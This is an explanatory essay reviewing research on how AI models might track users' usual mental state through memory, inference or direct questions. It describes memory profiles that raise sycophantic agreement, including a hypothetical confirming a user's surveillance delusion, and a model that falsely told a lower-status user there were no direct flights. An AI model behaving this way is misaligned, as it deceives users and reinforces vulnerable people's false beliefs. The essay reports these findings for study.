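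The notes record danger and not a person's usual state, so someone who declines slowly and never writes anything alarming may never trigger a note. The scope OpenAI announced in May covers mania and psychosis only if they lead to a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence.

By October 2026, OpenAI's help page stated that ChatGPT may still use context for safety reasons in rare, dangerous cases, even when a user has turned memory off or is in a temporary chat. The May announcement had not addressed this. The rule is sensible for people in danger, since someone planning suicide might well choose a temporary chat, but it also means that users can't fully opt out of having an earlier conversation affect a later one.

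No published outside test measures the summaries directly, but a test of a related feature, alerts to parents, suggests that independent checks are worth having. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The parents' side received no alerts. This doesn't show that the summaries fail, because alerts to parents and notes to the assistant are different mechanisms.

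### Whether memory leads to well-timed help

An assistant can remember a crisis perfectly and still handle the following weeks badly. Min and colleagues built their memory system to study whether an assistant's advice after a crisis suits the stage of recovery the person has reached.

Twenty-two people gave the researchers at least six months of their conversations with chatbots, with a median of 364 sessions each. A language model condensed these into facts and themes from each person's life, and a second model played the person. The researchers varied each simulated user's health knowledge (two levels), general tone (six) and tone when talking about health (six), which made 22 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 1,584 personas. Combining these with three kinds of crisis and three versions of the story gave 14,256 simulations, each 60 sessions long. Google's Gemma 4-31B played the assistant.

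For the first 30 sessions, the simulated user talked about everyday matters. In two of the three versions, a script then introduced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or acute anxiety. The user never mentioned the crisis again in one of these versions and returned to it one to three times in the other. On each return, the user might be recovering, stuck, torn between progress and hopelessness, or claiming to be fine while still showing distress. The third version had no crisis and served as a check.

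The researchers sorted users' recovery into four states, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine, and advice into three kinds: immediate calming, links to continuing support, and long-term habits. Advice was premature if it ran ahead of the user's state and the user hadn't invited it, for example urging someone still in danger to plan a lasting wellness routine. Advice lagged if the assistant was still offering breathing exercises to someone ready to look for a therapist.

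After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulated conversations. The rate was higher after a crisis for all 22 people. The share of advice that was well timed fell from 85.1% in the calm stretches to 80.6% after a crisis, when timing mattered more.

Premature advice fell from 20.8% when the user never brought the crisis up again to 14.9% when they did. These rates cover whole simulations, a broader measure that isn't comparable with the 7.4%. Lagging advice did not fall reliably. Users whose recovery had stalled received the most premature advice, at 18.4%, compared with 10.1% for those recovering steadily. An assistant that had made good use of its notes might have moved more slowly with the users who had stalled.

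Omissions were much more common than harmful advice. Only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis contained something the clinicians considered unproductive, and 68.9% included at least one thing they recommended. But when the user did not bring up the crisis again, the assistant left out expected support in 59.3% of sessions in the suicide simulations, 61.4% for self-harm and 82.7% for anxiety. When the user did, the figures were 30.8%, 38.3% and 66.8%. Most often the assistant failed to help plan the next steps or to follow up, which is the main thing that memory ought to make possible.

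It is less clear whether the assistant should always do so. Min and colleagues point out that someone who has chosen not to talk about a crisis may not welcome an unprompted reminder of it, and they don't recommend more intervention by default.

A user's tone also affected the help they got. The assistant gave advice in 65.4% of its turns with upset users, compared with 69.4% to 72.8% for the other five tones. It asked upset users more questions and gave them more affirmation, and its timing was best with them. Long-winded users got the most premature advice, at 19.0% compared with 16.3% for upset users. These gaps are small, but tone alone produced them, because the users' lives and crises were the same. An assistant that judges distress mainly from tone could underestimate the distress of a person who is always chatty.

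The study is sometimes hard to apply to the question of whether to keep a history, because every simulated assistant had memory. The calm stretches show what happens without a recent crisis, but the study had no assistants without notes for comparison. Memory could have made the advice better or worse.

The simulations also could not test whether a history reveals trouble in advance, because the script introduced the crisis in the thirty-first session and included no decline in the earlier ones. Real people may sleep less, write at odd hours or stop mentioning friends in the weeks before a crisis. A simulated user does this only if someone has already decided what the warning signs are, and a study would need to discover those signs.

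Simulation also can't show whether anyone would have been safer or felt better. The researchers chose how often users recovered or stalled, language models did most of the marking, and all the variety came from 22 lives. Reviewers found the simulated messages about as faithful to the personas as the real people's messages, at 87.9% and 88.0%, so the conversations are believable, but they don't predict what people in crisis do.

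In one of the study's quality checks, two researchers examined a sample of the facts that a language model had extracted from the donated chats and judged 83.6% of them faithful to the source. A history built this way would have roughly one doubtful entry in six. Other models may do better, but a baseline calculated from such a history would include its errors.

### Memory and agreement

A history can also make an assistant too agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. This is particularly dangerous for someone developing a delusion, who needs the assistant to remain unconvinced.

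*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real users. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked their ordinary questions to a chatbot set up for the study. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted the replies that did not suggest the person had done anything wrong.

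With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. A memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised that rate by 45 percentage points, and raised the rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini by 33 and 16 points. When these three models received the full conversations instead of a profile, their rates rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose clearly only with the full conversations, and GPT 5.1's did not change significantly with either.

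The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their effect. But *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory systems than with plain chat history, across three memory systems and five models, and traced much of it to the step that extracts the facts. One plausible reason is that extraction keeps what the user believed and drops the discussion around it, including any correction from the assistant. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes how the problem carries into later tasks, when the system retrieves an old belief where the task calls for evidence or more recent information. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the problem to include cases where a stored belief shifts the reply despite having no bearing on an objective answer.

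A rise in agreement is a problem only if the user is mistaken, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted only agreement with claims that called for a challenge. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages containing such claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase was due to the profile matching the user and not simply to the extra text.

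In the Meta study, the profile's effect was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes messages, so on average the models were no more resistant when the consequences were serious, as they can be for people who are unwell. Even with no profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34.2% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. Many people with delusions would fall in the first group, because they tend to hold their delusions firmly.

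None of these studies involved people with delusions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their personalisation test as a stress test with artificial users. Still, an example shows how the harm could arise. A man might tell an assistant in March that his employer is watching him through his phone, and the system might store this as a fact about his situation. If he asks for help with a new phone in May, the assistant might recommend one that his employer can't monitor, which would confirm the belief even though neither of them had raised it in that conversation.

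The objection is stronger against the way many assistants remember than against keeping a history at all. Memory had only small effects on GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, so it need not make a model much more agreeable, although the Claude models rarely agreed inappropriately to begin with. A system could store the man's remark as something he reported on a certain date. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting profiles when a task calls for correction. A baseline also needs different information from a profile. It can consist of hours, message lengths and the gaps between conversations, which contain no opinions for an assistant to agree with. Whether such a record would avoid the problem is untested.

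### When the history begins in illness

If an assistant gathers a person's history while they are already unwell, it will record the illness as their usual state. Hospital staff make the same mistake when they assume that a confused patient is "always like this", but the assistant would also have figures that appear to support it.

Suppose a system uses the ring study's method, and a woman who normally sleeps eight hours starts using it during a manic episode, when she sleeps four. After 30 days her recorded mean is four hours. When she recovers and sleeps eight, the system calculates a 100% increase, so her first healthy night looks like the most abnormal one in the record. After 30 nights of normal sleep, the mean has reached six. If she then relapses and sleeps four hours, the system calculates a 33% drop, although the drop from her true baseline is 50%.

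Shimgekar and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem because they recruited people who experienced everyday stress, and their record of each person began on the first day of the study. Any stress that participants brought with them became part of their baseline.

Slow change causes a related problem even if the person was well at the start, because the baseline shifts with them. Suppose someone's sleep shortens by *c* minutes each night. After *n* nights they are sleeping *cn* minutes less than at the start, but only about *cn*/2 minutes less than the mean of all earlier nights. At three minutes a night for 60 nights, their sleep has shortened by three hours, but the system reports a drop of about an hour and a half. With a baseline taken from the previous seven nights, it would report just 12 minutes. Chat memory that favours recent sessions is closer to the seven-night baseline, and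 so is worst at detecting the gradual decline that its supporters most want to catch.

It is unclear how often histories begin during an illness. Min and colleagues note that many people who come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support first used it for everyday tasks and confided in it only once they trusted it. Their early record may include a healthy period, if the system has kept it. Others open an account because they can't sleep and have nobody to talk to, so their early record is a poor baseline.

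A system can reduce the damage by keeping an early period as a fixed reference, or by letting the person mark which months were good ones. It can also compare the person's current state with the population norm. Four hours of sleep a night for a month is low by that norm, even if it is typical of the woman's own record. This check fails when the signs of illness fall within the ordinary range, as they may for someone who has been mildly depressed for two years and writes the short, flat messages that plenty of healthy people write. More history from the same period would not correct the error, because it would show the same pattern.

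## The view that a person's usual state can be inferred from a few messages

A reader can often guess a stranger's age, education and mood from a page of their writing, and may also sense how they usually write. If a language model can do the same, it might estimate what is normal for a user from their first few messages, without storing anything. This would help people who keep memory turned off and people who first open an assistant in the middle of a crisis. It would also have the same privacy advantage as judging only the present conversation, although privacy law might still apply to the estimate.

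Inferring a person's usual state from a few messages has some precedent. Psychologists estimate people's earlier ability by having them read fifty words aloud. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language models guessed the traits of social media users at better than chance, in one case nearly as well as people did. An assistant that recognised that the nightclub promoter works nights could answer her message at ten to three in the morning without alarm, even if she had never written to it.

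### Written profiles and hidden estimates

A model can write down its guesses about a user as a profile. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from a person's exported chats and then writes hypotheses that go beyond what the person said, each with a level of confidence. The design comes from an earlier system that revised its hypotheses as new evidence arrived. From a single conversation, a model might write "works nights, 60% confident", and the user could read and correct it.

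A model may also form an estimate of the user that it never puts into words. This estimate exists as patterns in the numbers the model computes while processing text, and researchers try to read it with probes.

A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. A linear probe calculates *p* = σ(*w* · *x*), where *x* is the list of numbers and *w* is a list of learned weights. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If a probe can tell older users from younger ones, the numbers contain information about age, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

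### From the dashboard to real conversations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, a small open model. They had no suitable real conversations, so they used two language models to generate 13,900 in which the user had a given trait. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained the probe on the model's activity at that point. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of the conversations they had not been trained on.

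The researchers then displayed the readings on a dashboard beside a live chat. Nineteen people tried it, most of them students or researchers. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education matched what the participants had reported 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The estimates also affected the model's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers lowered its internal estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

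Later work casts doubt on the high accuracy figures. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and short strings of letters in the same invented conversations, without using a language model, and it did about as well as the probes. When Garg trained it on conversations written by one language model and tested it on conversations written by the other, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned how one model portrays people with each trait. Garg points out that this doesn't show the model lacks a user model. The conversations were written to display each trait, so they can't show whether it has one.

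Neplenbroek and colleagues used real conversations from a project that recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries. They asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to pick the user's group for seven traits in 7,481 conversations. The table compares its F1 scores with those from always guessing the most common group. In a task like this, an F1 score is roughly the percentage of correct answers.

| Trait | Probes, invented chats | Wording alone, invented chats | Kimi K2.6, real chats | Commonest group, real chats |
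|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | – | – |
| English proficiency | – | – | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Marital status | – | – | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | – | – | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | – | – | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group only on gender and English proficiency. It tended to assume that users were young, male and native speakers. Higher scores may be possible, because the researchers had turned off Kimi's reasoning mode to save money and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the results suggest that invented conversations make the task look much easier than it is.

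Temperament seems even harder to infer. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, two models were given people's Facebook activity from two consecutive years. The correlations between their combined guesses and people's own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.31. The lowest was for neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood, which is probably the trait closest to a person's usual emotional state.

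### Why a correct guess is not a baseline

Even if an assistant guessed a person's age or job and read their tone perfectly, it would not know that person's own average or how much they usually vary around it. Age and job only describe groups the person belongs to, and tone only shows how they are now.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated how much a single piece of writing reveals about its author's average. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users who were active in at least three forums, and had a language model score the posts on 26 measures of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They treated each score as the sum of a stable trait (τ), a passing state (σ) and measurement error (ε). The share of variation that comes from stable differences between people is then

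Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + Var(σ) + Var(ε)).

About 26% of the variation in trait scores came from differences between people, and the other 74% came from differences between posts by the same person. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes that the 74% includes measurement noise. This noise may be large, because the study's two scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait. Whether the variation between posts comes from mood, setting or error, it makes one post a poor guide for an assistant trying to infer the author's usual state.

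Six messages from the same evening are weak evidence of a person's usual state, because they share a mood and often a subject. They also can't show how much the person varies from week to week. Any illness that already shows in the writing will distort the estimate, as Alzheimer's disease can distort the reading test.

Suppose bartenders go to bed at 3 a.m. on average, give or take an hour, but one who works the lunch shift is normally asleep by 11 p.m., give or take half an hour. If she messages an assistant at 2:50 a.m., she is up nearly four hours late, which is more than seven times her usual variation. An assistant that has correctly worked out her job but doesn't know her shift would see the message as ordinary.

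The assistant could make the opposite mistake with an accountant who has written novels after midnight for twenty years. Most accountants may be asleep by then, but the assistant would be wrong to worry about him. Using narrower groups would help somewhat, but the assistant can only know that the bartender works lunches if she has mentioned it.

Someone's present mood is also hard to read, because people show their moods differently. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) collected 7,680 short surveys from 97 adolescents, with texts and ratings of their negative emotions. Models trained on the whole group explained 11% to 38% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the emotion. When tested on one adolescent at a time, the same models explained an average of only 6% to 11%, and for some adolescents the text explained almost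 nothing. The useful words also differed, with one participant feeling worse when writing about family and another when writing about the past.

A sign that distinguishes people from one another may not reveal when one of them changes. In *The relationship between linguistic expression and symptoms of depression*, O'Dea, Boonstra and colleagues (2018) found links between language and differences in symptoms across 38 bloggers, but no robust link between a blogger's language and changes in their own symptoms. The reverse can also happen. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, people's daily writing was more self-focused on days when they were more stressed than usual, but self-focus did not reliably distinguish more stressed people from less stressed ones.

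### Signs of depression in ChatGPT histories

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, is the largest direct test of what a person's chats reveal about depression. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The participants also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

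Those 195 people had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for everyone else. They used words such as "I" and "me" 30.8 times per thousand words, compared with 25.3. Mental health was the main topic of 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1%.

These differences are real but too small to identify individuals reliably. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from language alone who had scored 10 or more, and the best had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.591. AUROC is the probability that, given one random person from each group, the classifier gives the higher score to the person with more symptoms. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1, so this one would rank about 59 in every 100 pairs correctly.

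At its default threshold, the classifier had a recall of 0.487 and a precision of 0.341. Among these 766 people, that means it would find about 95 of the 195 with more symptoms and wrongly flag about 180 others. About 34% of the people it flagged had more symptoms, a modest improvement on the 25% expected from flagging everyone.

The study also used far more than a few messages, with the median participant contributing about 105 conversations. The researchers repeated their group comparisons using only the two weeks before the questionnaire, when the median was seven conversations. The late-night difference remained, but the difference in first-person language was no longer statistically significant. The classifier only counted words in certain categories, so a modern language model that processes meaning might predict better. Sehgal and colleagues consider their result too weak to justify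 screening people's private chats without telling them.

The study relates each person's history to one symptom score, so it compares people with one another and doesn't track change. Someone who uses "I" 31 times per thousand words may be depressed or may always have written that way.

Some evidence suggests that these signs also change with a person's symptoms. *Smartphone language and resting‐state EEG indicators of self‐focused attention* cites earlier work by the same team in which more first-person language in phone messages predicted a higher chance of a depressive episode up to six weeks later. It also describes language data as noisy and the effects as small.

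In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) followed 1,146 German adults for six months. In an exploratory analysis, people reported more symptoms when a larger share of their phone use than usual took place at night. But *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found no link between night-time phone use and depressed mood, whether comparing different people or the same person over time. Wang and colleagues could also tell what was usual for each person only because they had months of records, whereas this view assumes a few messages are enough.

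### Who gets misjudged

An average error rate can hide much worse errors for some groups. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined the Facebook posts of 868 Americans. Half were Black and half white, matched by age and gender, according to Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*. Frequent use of "I" was associated with depression in the white participants but not in the Black participants, according to the summary in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*. An assistant that relied on this marker could miss depression in Black users more often, and its overall accuracy might not reveal the problem.

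De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the setting could explain the finding. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations. He also argued that newer models might recognise expressions of depression that the study's older models missed. Private chats with an assistant would be a good place to test this, but only 12 Black participants in the Penn study scored 10 or more, which is too few for such a test.

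A user's profile can also distort how a model interprets emotions. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, a man unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to identify what he is most likely to feel. The researchers added a description of the user as either wealthy and well connected or facing hardship. The questions were about other people, so these details should not have affected the answers.

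The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, usually for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the privileged profiles and 77.4% with the disadvantaged ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and a small amount of extra training narrowed the gap in two smaller models, so the problem may be fixable. But the researchers supplied these profiles, and a profile that the model inferred could cause the same distortion and also be wrong.

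In the dashboard study, the chatbot suggested dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender, because it had misclassified him as a woman. A woman in the study got better answers after she set her gender to male.

In real conversations, though, stereotyping by group may have only small effects on advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues added salary questions to people's earlier chats and found that the recommended figure differed by at most $571 on average between the most different groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier chat mattered most, so someone who had discussed luxury travel tended to get a higher figure than someone who had been looking for a job. An assistant that judged temperament from the topic of a chat might decide that a novelist researching grief is gloomy.

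### Treating the guess as a question

Someone who favours inference can accept all of this and still use the guess to help the assistant choose a question. The assistant can ask the bartender whether she is usually up at 2:50 a.m. rather than assume that she is, and her answer will be about her rather than bartenders in general. A written profile with levels of confidence suits this approach because it shows which guesses need checking.

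Hidden estimates are harder to check. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a model's inferences about its user are difficult to read out because they have no fixed place in the text it is processing. Chen and colleagues' participants valued being able to correct the dashboard. An ordinary chat window has no such display, so a user who gets a strangely cautious reply cannot tell whether the assistant has taken her for a teenager.

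Another problem with the reply is that a guess can stop the assistant from asking. If it is confident that a user tends bar, it may not ask about her sleep, though she is the person who most needs to be asked. It would often fail to ask people who differ from their group and people whose signs of distress it reads poorly. It would be safer for the assistant to treat a guess as a possible reason to ask, but never as a reason not to. If a message sent at 2:50 a.m. was also racing and grandiose, the assistant would then ask about sleep whatever it believed about the user's job.

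## The view that assistants should ask the person or someone who knows them

An assistant can ask the bookkeeper when he usually goes to bed, and he can answer in one line or decline to. People who favour asking point out that users know their own baselines, so the assistant needs neither months of stored chats nor a guess based on someone's job. Users also learn what the assistant is trying to find out, which they would not if it silently estimated their state.

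Suppose his message arrives early on a Thursday. The assistant responds to the business idea, then asks how much he has slept over the past few nights and whether that is usual for him. He replies that he has slept about three hours a night since Sunday, normally sleeps seven, and has never felt better. The assistant asks whether he gets tired during the day and whether anyone close to him has mentioned a change. He writes that he isn't tired at all, but that his sister told him on Tuesday he was talking too fast to follow, which started the quarrel.

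The assistant now knows his usual sleep, how far he has moved from it, when the change began and what an informant noticed. His answer about tiredness also helps, because people with insomnia usually feel worn out, whereas a reduced need for sleep is a symptom of hypomania. The assistant can tell him that several nights like this are a reason to ring a doctor today, even though he feels well, and suggest that he put off any large payments. The promoter would answer the same questions by saying that she has finished work at three and slept until noon for six years, and the assistant could then go back to discussing her theory of music.

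Current models may not ask such questions reliably, since in K-Bench they were much weaker at exploring risk than at clinical judgement.

### Why a silent guess may wrong someone

There is also a moral argument for asking, which Slack and Barclay (2023) apply to digital phenotyping in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*. Digital phenotyping means tracking a person's state through phone or wearable data such as sleep, movement and messaging. If the data suggest that a patient is depressed and the patient disagrees, Slack and Barclay expect clinicians to side with the data too readily. Clinicians often find people with a psychiatric history less credible, and the data look objective in a field that has no blood test for depression. They may then treat the patient's denial as another symptom, so that nothing the patient says can correct a mistake.

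Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice against a group they belong to. It is one kind of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to a person as someone who knows things. Slack and Barclay retell the case of a young man on a ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader. His psychiatrist dismissed the claim as a delusion, but it was true. In another case, staff detained a man with a history of psychosis after he was "excessively polite" and wore a suit to his grandmother's funeral, which they took for grandiosity.

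The argument is about clinics, but it seems at least as strong for an assistant that infers illness without telling the user, since she can't dispute a conclusion she has never seen. The data may also have an innocent explanation that only she can supply. In one of Slack and Barclay's examples, someone moves less and sees fewer people because of a broken leg. Slack and Barclay conclude that a result from such a tool should at most trigger a conversation, and never by itself justify detention or treatment.

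They also accept that delusions can legitimately lower a person's credibility, and they don't try to settle which should prevail when the person's account and the data disagree. This is a serious gap for an assistant that relies on asking, because some illnesses that change people's behaviour also make their account of it less reliable.

### When the person cannot see the change

Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, assessed 52 people admitted to a hospital in Taiwan with mania. Patients with more severe mania had poorer insight, meaning less awareness of being ill, with a correlation of 0.81. The mania scale includes an item on insight, which accounts for some of this, but elevated mood by itself still correlated with poor insight at 0.71. The patients had been in hospital for about three weeks on average and were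 settled enough to interview, so people at the height of an episode probably have even less insight.

Psychosis causes similar difficulties. According to *Cognitive insight and introspective accuracy in individuals with bipolar disorder*, people with psychotic symptoms have a very limited ability to review their own thinking and correct its errors, and studies have found them more confident in their beliefs. If an assistant asked whether his recent fear was usual for him, a man who believes his employer is watching him might well say that the fear was new because the surveillance was new too.

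When people with bipolar disorder rate their own mood, their ratings track clinicians' ratings more consistently for depression than for mania. *Electronic self-monitoring of mood using IT platforms in adult patients* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies in which people with the disorder rated their mood on a computer or phone, usually every day. Their ratings tracked clinicians' ratings of depression in all six studies that compared them, but tracked ratings of mania in only two of seven. *Mood, activity, and sleep measured via daily smartphone-based self-monitoring in young patients* reports the same difference among people with a recent diagnosis.

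The obvious explanation, poor insight, may be incomplete. One of the two successful studies combined 80 outpatients with 27 inpatients and found a correlation of 0.83 between patients' own ratings and clinicians' mania ratings. Two earlier reports using the same software, on 80 outpatients alone, had found no significant link. Perhaps the outpatients had too little mania for it to show up in their ratings. A person may also accurately report feeling extremely high while denying that this is an illness.

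An assistant should ask about facts before it asks for a judgement. A person needs less insight to answer "How many hours did you sleep last night?" than "Are you becoming manic?" "Is this usual for you?" falls between the two, because the person has to compare the present with what is normal for them.

The assistant also has reason to give more weight to an admission of change than to a denial. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 of every 100 well people who sent the bookkeeper's message would call it usual for them, as would 60 of every 100 people in a manic episode. That answer would reduce the odds of mania by only a third, since 60/90 is two thirds. Saying it was new would multiply the odds by four, since 40 of the 100 people with mania would say so and only 10 of the 100 well people. The same imbalance arises whenever many ill people believe they are well.

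Frequent questions may themselves do some harm. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues raise the possibility that monitoring one's mood encourages depressive rumination. In a trial they review, 78 patients either monitored themselves daily on a smartphone, with feedback to them and their clinicians, or received usual care and a phone without the system. The main comparison showed no significant difference in symptoms, but in further analyses the monitored group had more depressive symptoms and fewer manic ones. An assistant that asked everyone about their mood every evening might make some of them worse.

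### Signs that belong to one person

People who have been ill before often know how an episode begins for them. Andrade-González, Álvarez-Cadenas and colleagues (2020), in *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder*, reviewed 22 studies covering 1,809 adults. Before a relapse into mania or hypomania, patients commonly became more talkative and energetic, had racing thoughts and spent too much. Before depression, they lost interest in things and slept more. The warning period mostly averaged between a week and a month before a manic or hypomanic relapse, and between 11 days and four months before a depressive one. That would often leave time for an assistant's question to help.

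Some signs would never appear on a general list. In one study in the review, more than 70% of patients named signs unique to them, such as "getting very angry with my ex-wife" or becoming more sensitive to racism. In another, patients and relatives mentioned reddened eyes and listening to loud music. Population norms don't help with signs like these. Even with a long record of typed messages, an assistant might never learn that its user was listening to loud music, but the user could tell it.

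Much of this evidence relies on patients' memories of what came before an episode, and it is easy to see warning signs in hindsight. *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* cites a review of how well early signs predict relapse in psychosis. Across studies, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 80% (median 61%) and specificity from 38% to 100% (median 81%). These wide ranges suggest that accuracy depends heavily on which signs researchers track and how often they check them.

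Relapse can also come with very little warning. In *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia*, Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues (2013) describe two of their own studies in which patients were still in remission at the last visit before they relapsed. Caregivers estimated that symptoms had been recognisable for 16 days on average before psychosis returned, but for only a few days in several cases. More frequent checks might have picked up subtler changes. Some patients can't tell an assistant which warning signs to look for. One person interviewed for *Perception of risk of relapse among patients* insisted that "there are no warning signs", and someone in a first episode has no earlier one to learn from.

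### Plans made while well

A relapse signature is a written list of one person's early signs of relapse. An advance statement records what the person would like to happen if they become unwell. People write both while they are well, so neither depends on their insight during an episode. National guidelines in Scotland and Australia recommend strategies based on early signs as part of routine psychosis care.

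Software can already use a relapse signature. In the trials described in *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients*, an app prompts patients once a day, at a time they choose, to record their sleep, medication, anxiety and drinking. It also asks whether they have any of their individual warning signs, and patients can add as many personal measures as they like. The researchers left suicidal thoughts out of the daily questions, partly for ethical reasons.

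A user could give a general-purpose assistant something similar. After recovering, the bookkeeper might write that he usually sleeps seven hours, and that before his last episode he slept under five for three nights, sent long unbroken messages and decided to start a company. He might add that if two of these signs return, he would like the assistant to show him the note, ask about his sleep, encourage him to ring his sister and refuse to help him move his savings that night. A hundred-word note like this would probably help the assistant judge his message more than a year of ordinary memory notes would.

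Such a plan also partly answers the objection about epistemic injustice. When the assistant doubts what the bookkeeper says at 2:50 a.m., it relies on what he wrote himself in a better month, so it is weighing two of his own accounts against each other.

While he is ill, he may order the assistant to delete the note. He may also have a good reason to delete it when he is well, and the assistant could struggle to tell whether he is ill or well. He could settle this in advance, for example by writing that a cancellation takes effect only after two days. But the plan helps only if the assistant follows it. Slack and Barclay cite research in which staff ignored advance directives that patients had written while they were well, and an assistant could also fail to follow the note if its memory system didn't retrieve it.

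### What other people notice

Relatives may be most useful in mania, where people's own accounts are least reliable. In one study that Andrade-González and colleagues review, 47% of relatives reported changes in behaviour before mania, such as the patient talking more, compared with 22% of patients. More patients than relatives reported changes in the patient's thinking, such as poor concentration (35% compared with 18%). The two groups' reports were much closer before depression.

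Relatives may also notice a return of schizophrenia earlier. Emsley and colleagues describe interviews with 145 patients and 80 family members, in which about half the patients and 68% of the relatives said the first noticeable symptoms appeared at least a week before relapse. In another study they cite, 75% of relatives noticed changes two to four weeks before.

Informants' answers can be tested more strictly for delirium, because a clinician can examine the patient soon afterwards. *SQiD, the Single Question in Delirium* (Sands, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) studied 122 cancer inpatients in Sydney. Staff asked a relative, friend or carer whether the patient had "been more confused lately". Psychiatrists who didn't know the informants' answers also interviewed 73 of the patients. They diagnosed delirium in 27 (38%) of the 71 patients for whom the paper gives a diagnosis.

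Specificity was 87%, so informants rarely reported new confusion in patients without delirium. The negative predictive value, which is the share of "no" answers that were right, was 74%. That sounds reassuring until one compares it with the starting point. Since 38% of the patients had delirium, a "no" only reduced the chance to about 26%. A "yes" raised it to about two thirds, judging by the reported sensitivity and specificity. (One sentence in the paper puts it at a third, which doesn't fit those figures.)

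The question identified only 44% of the cases. It did worst with patients whose delirium made them slow and quiet, identifying five of 16. Trained nurses using a standard bedside test found only one of these patients.

An earlier pilot by Hendry, Quinn and colleagues (2015), *Informant single screening questions for delirium and dementia in acute care*, produced many more false alarms. The researchers recruited 161 older hospital patients and obtained answers from informants for 70. They asked the informants how the patient's memory had changed with the current illness and counted any worsening as a positive result. This caught 10 of the 13 patients with delirium but flagged 25 of the 57 without it, a specificity of 56%.

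Hendry and colleagues describe the 57 patients without delirium as having normal cognition, but at least 32 of them scored below the usual cut-off on the Mini-Mental State Examination. Forty-five of all 70 patients scored below it, and at most 13 of those had delirium.

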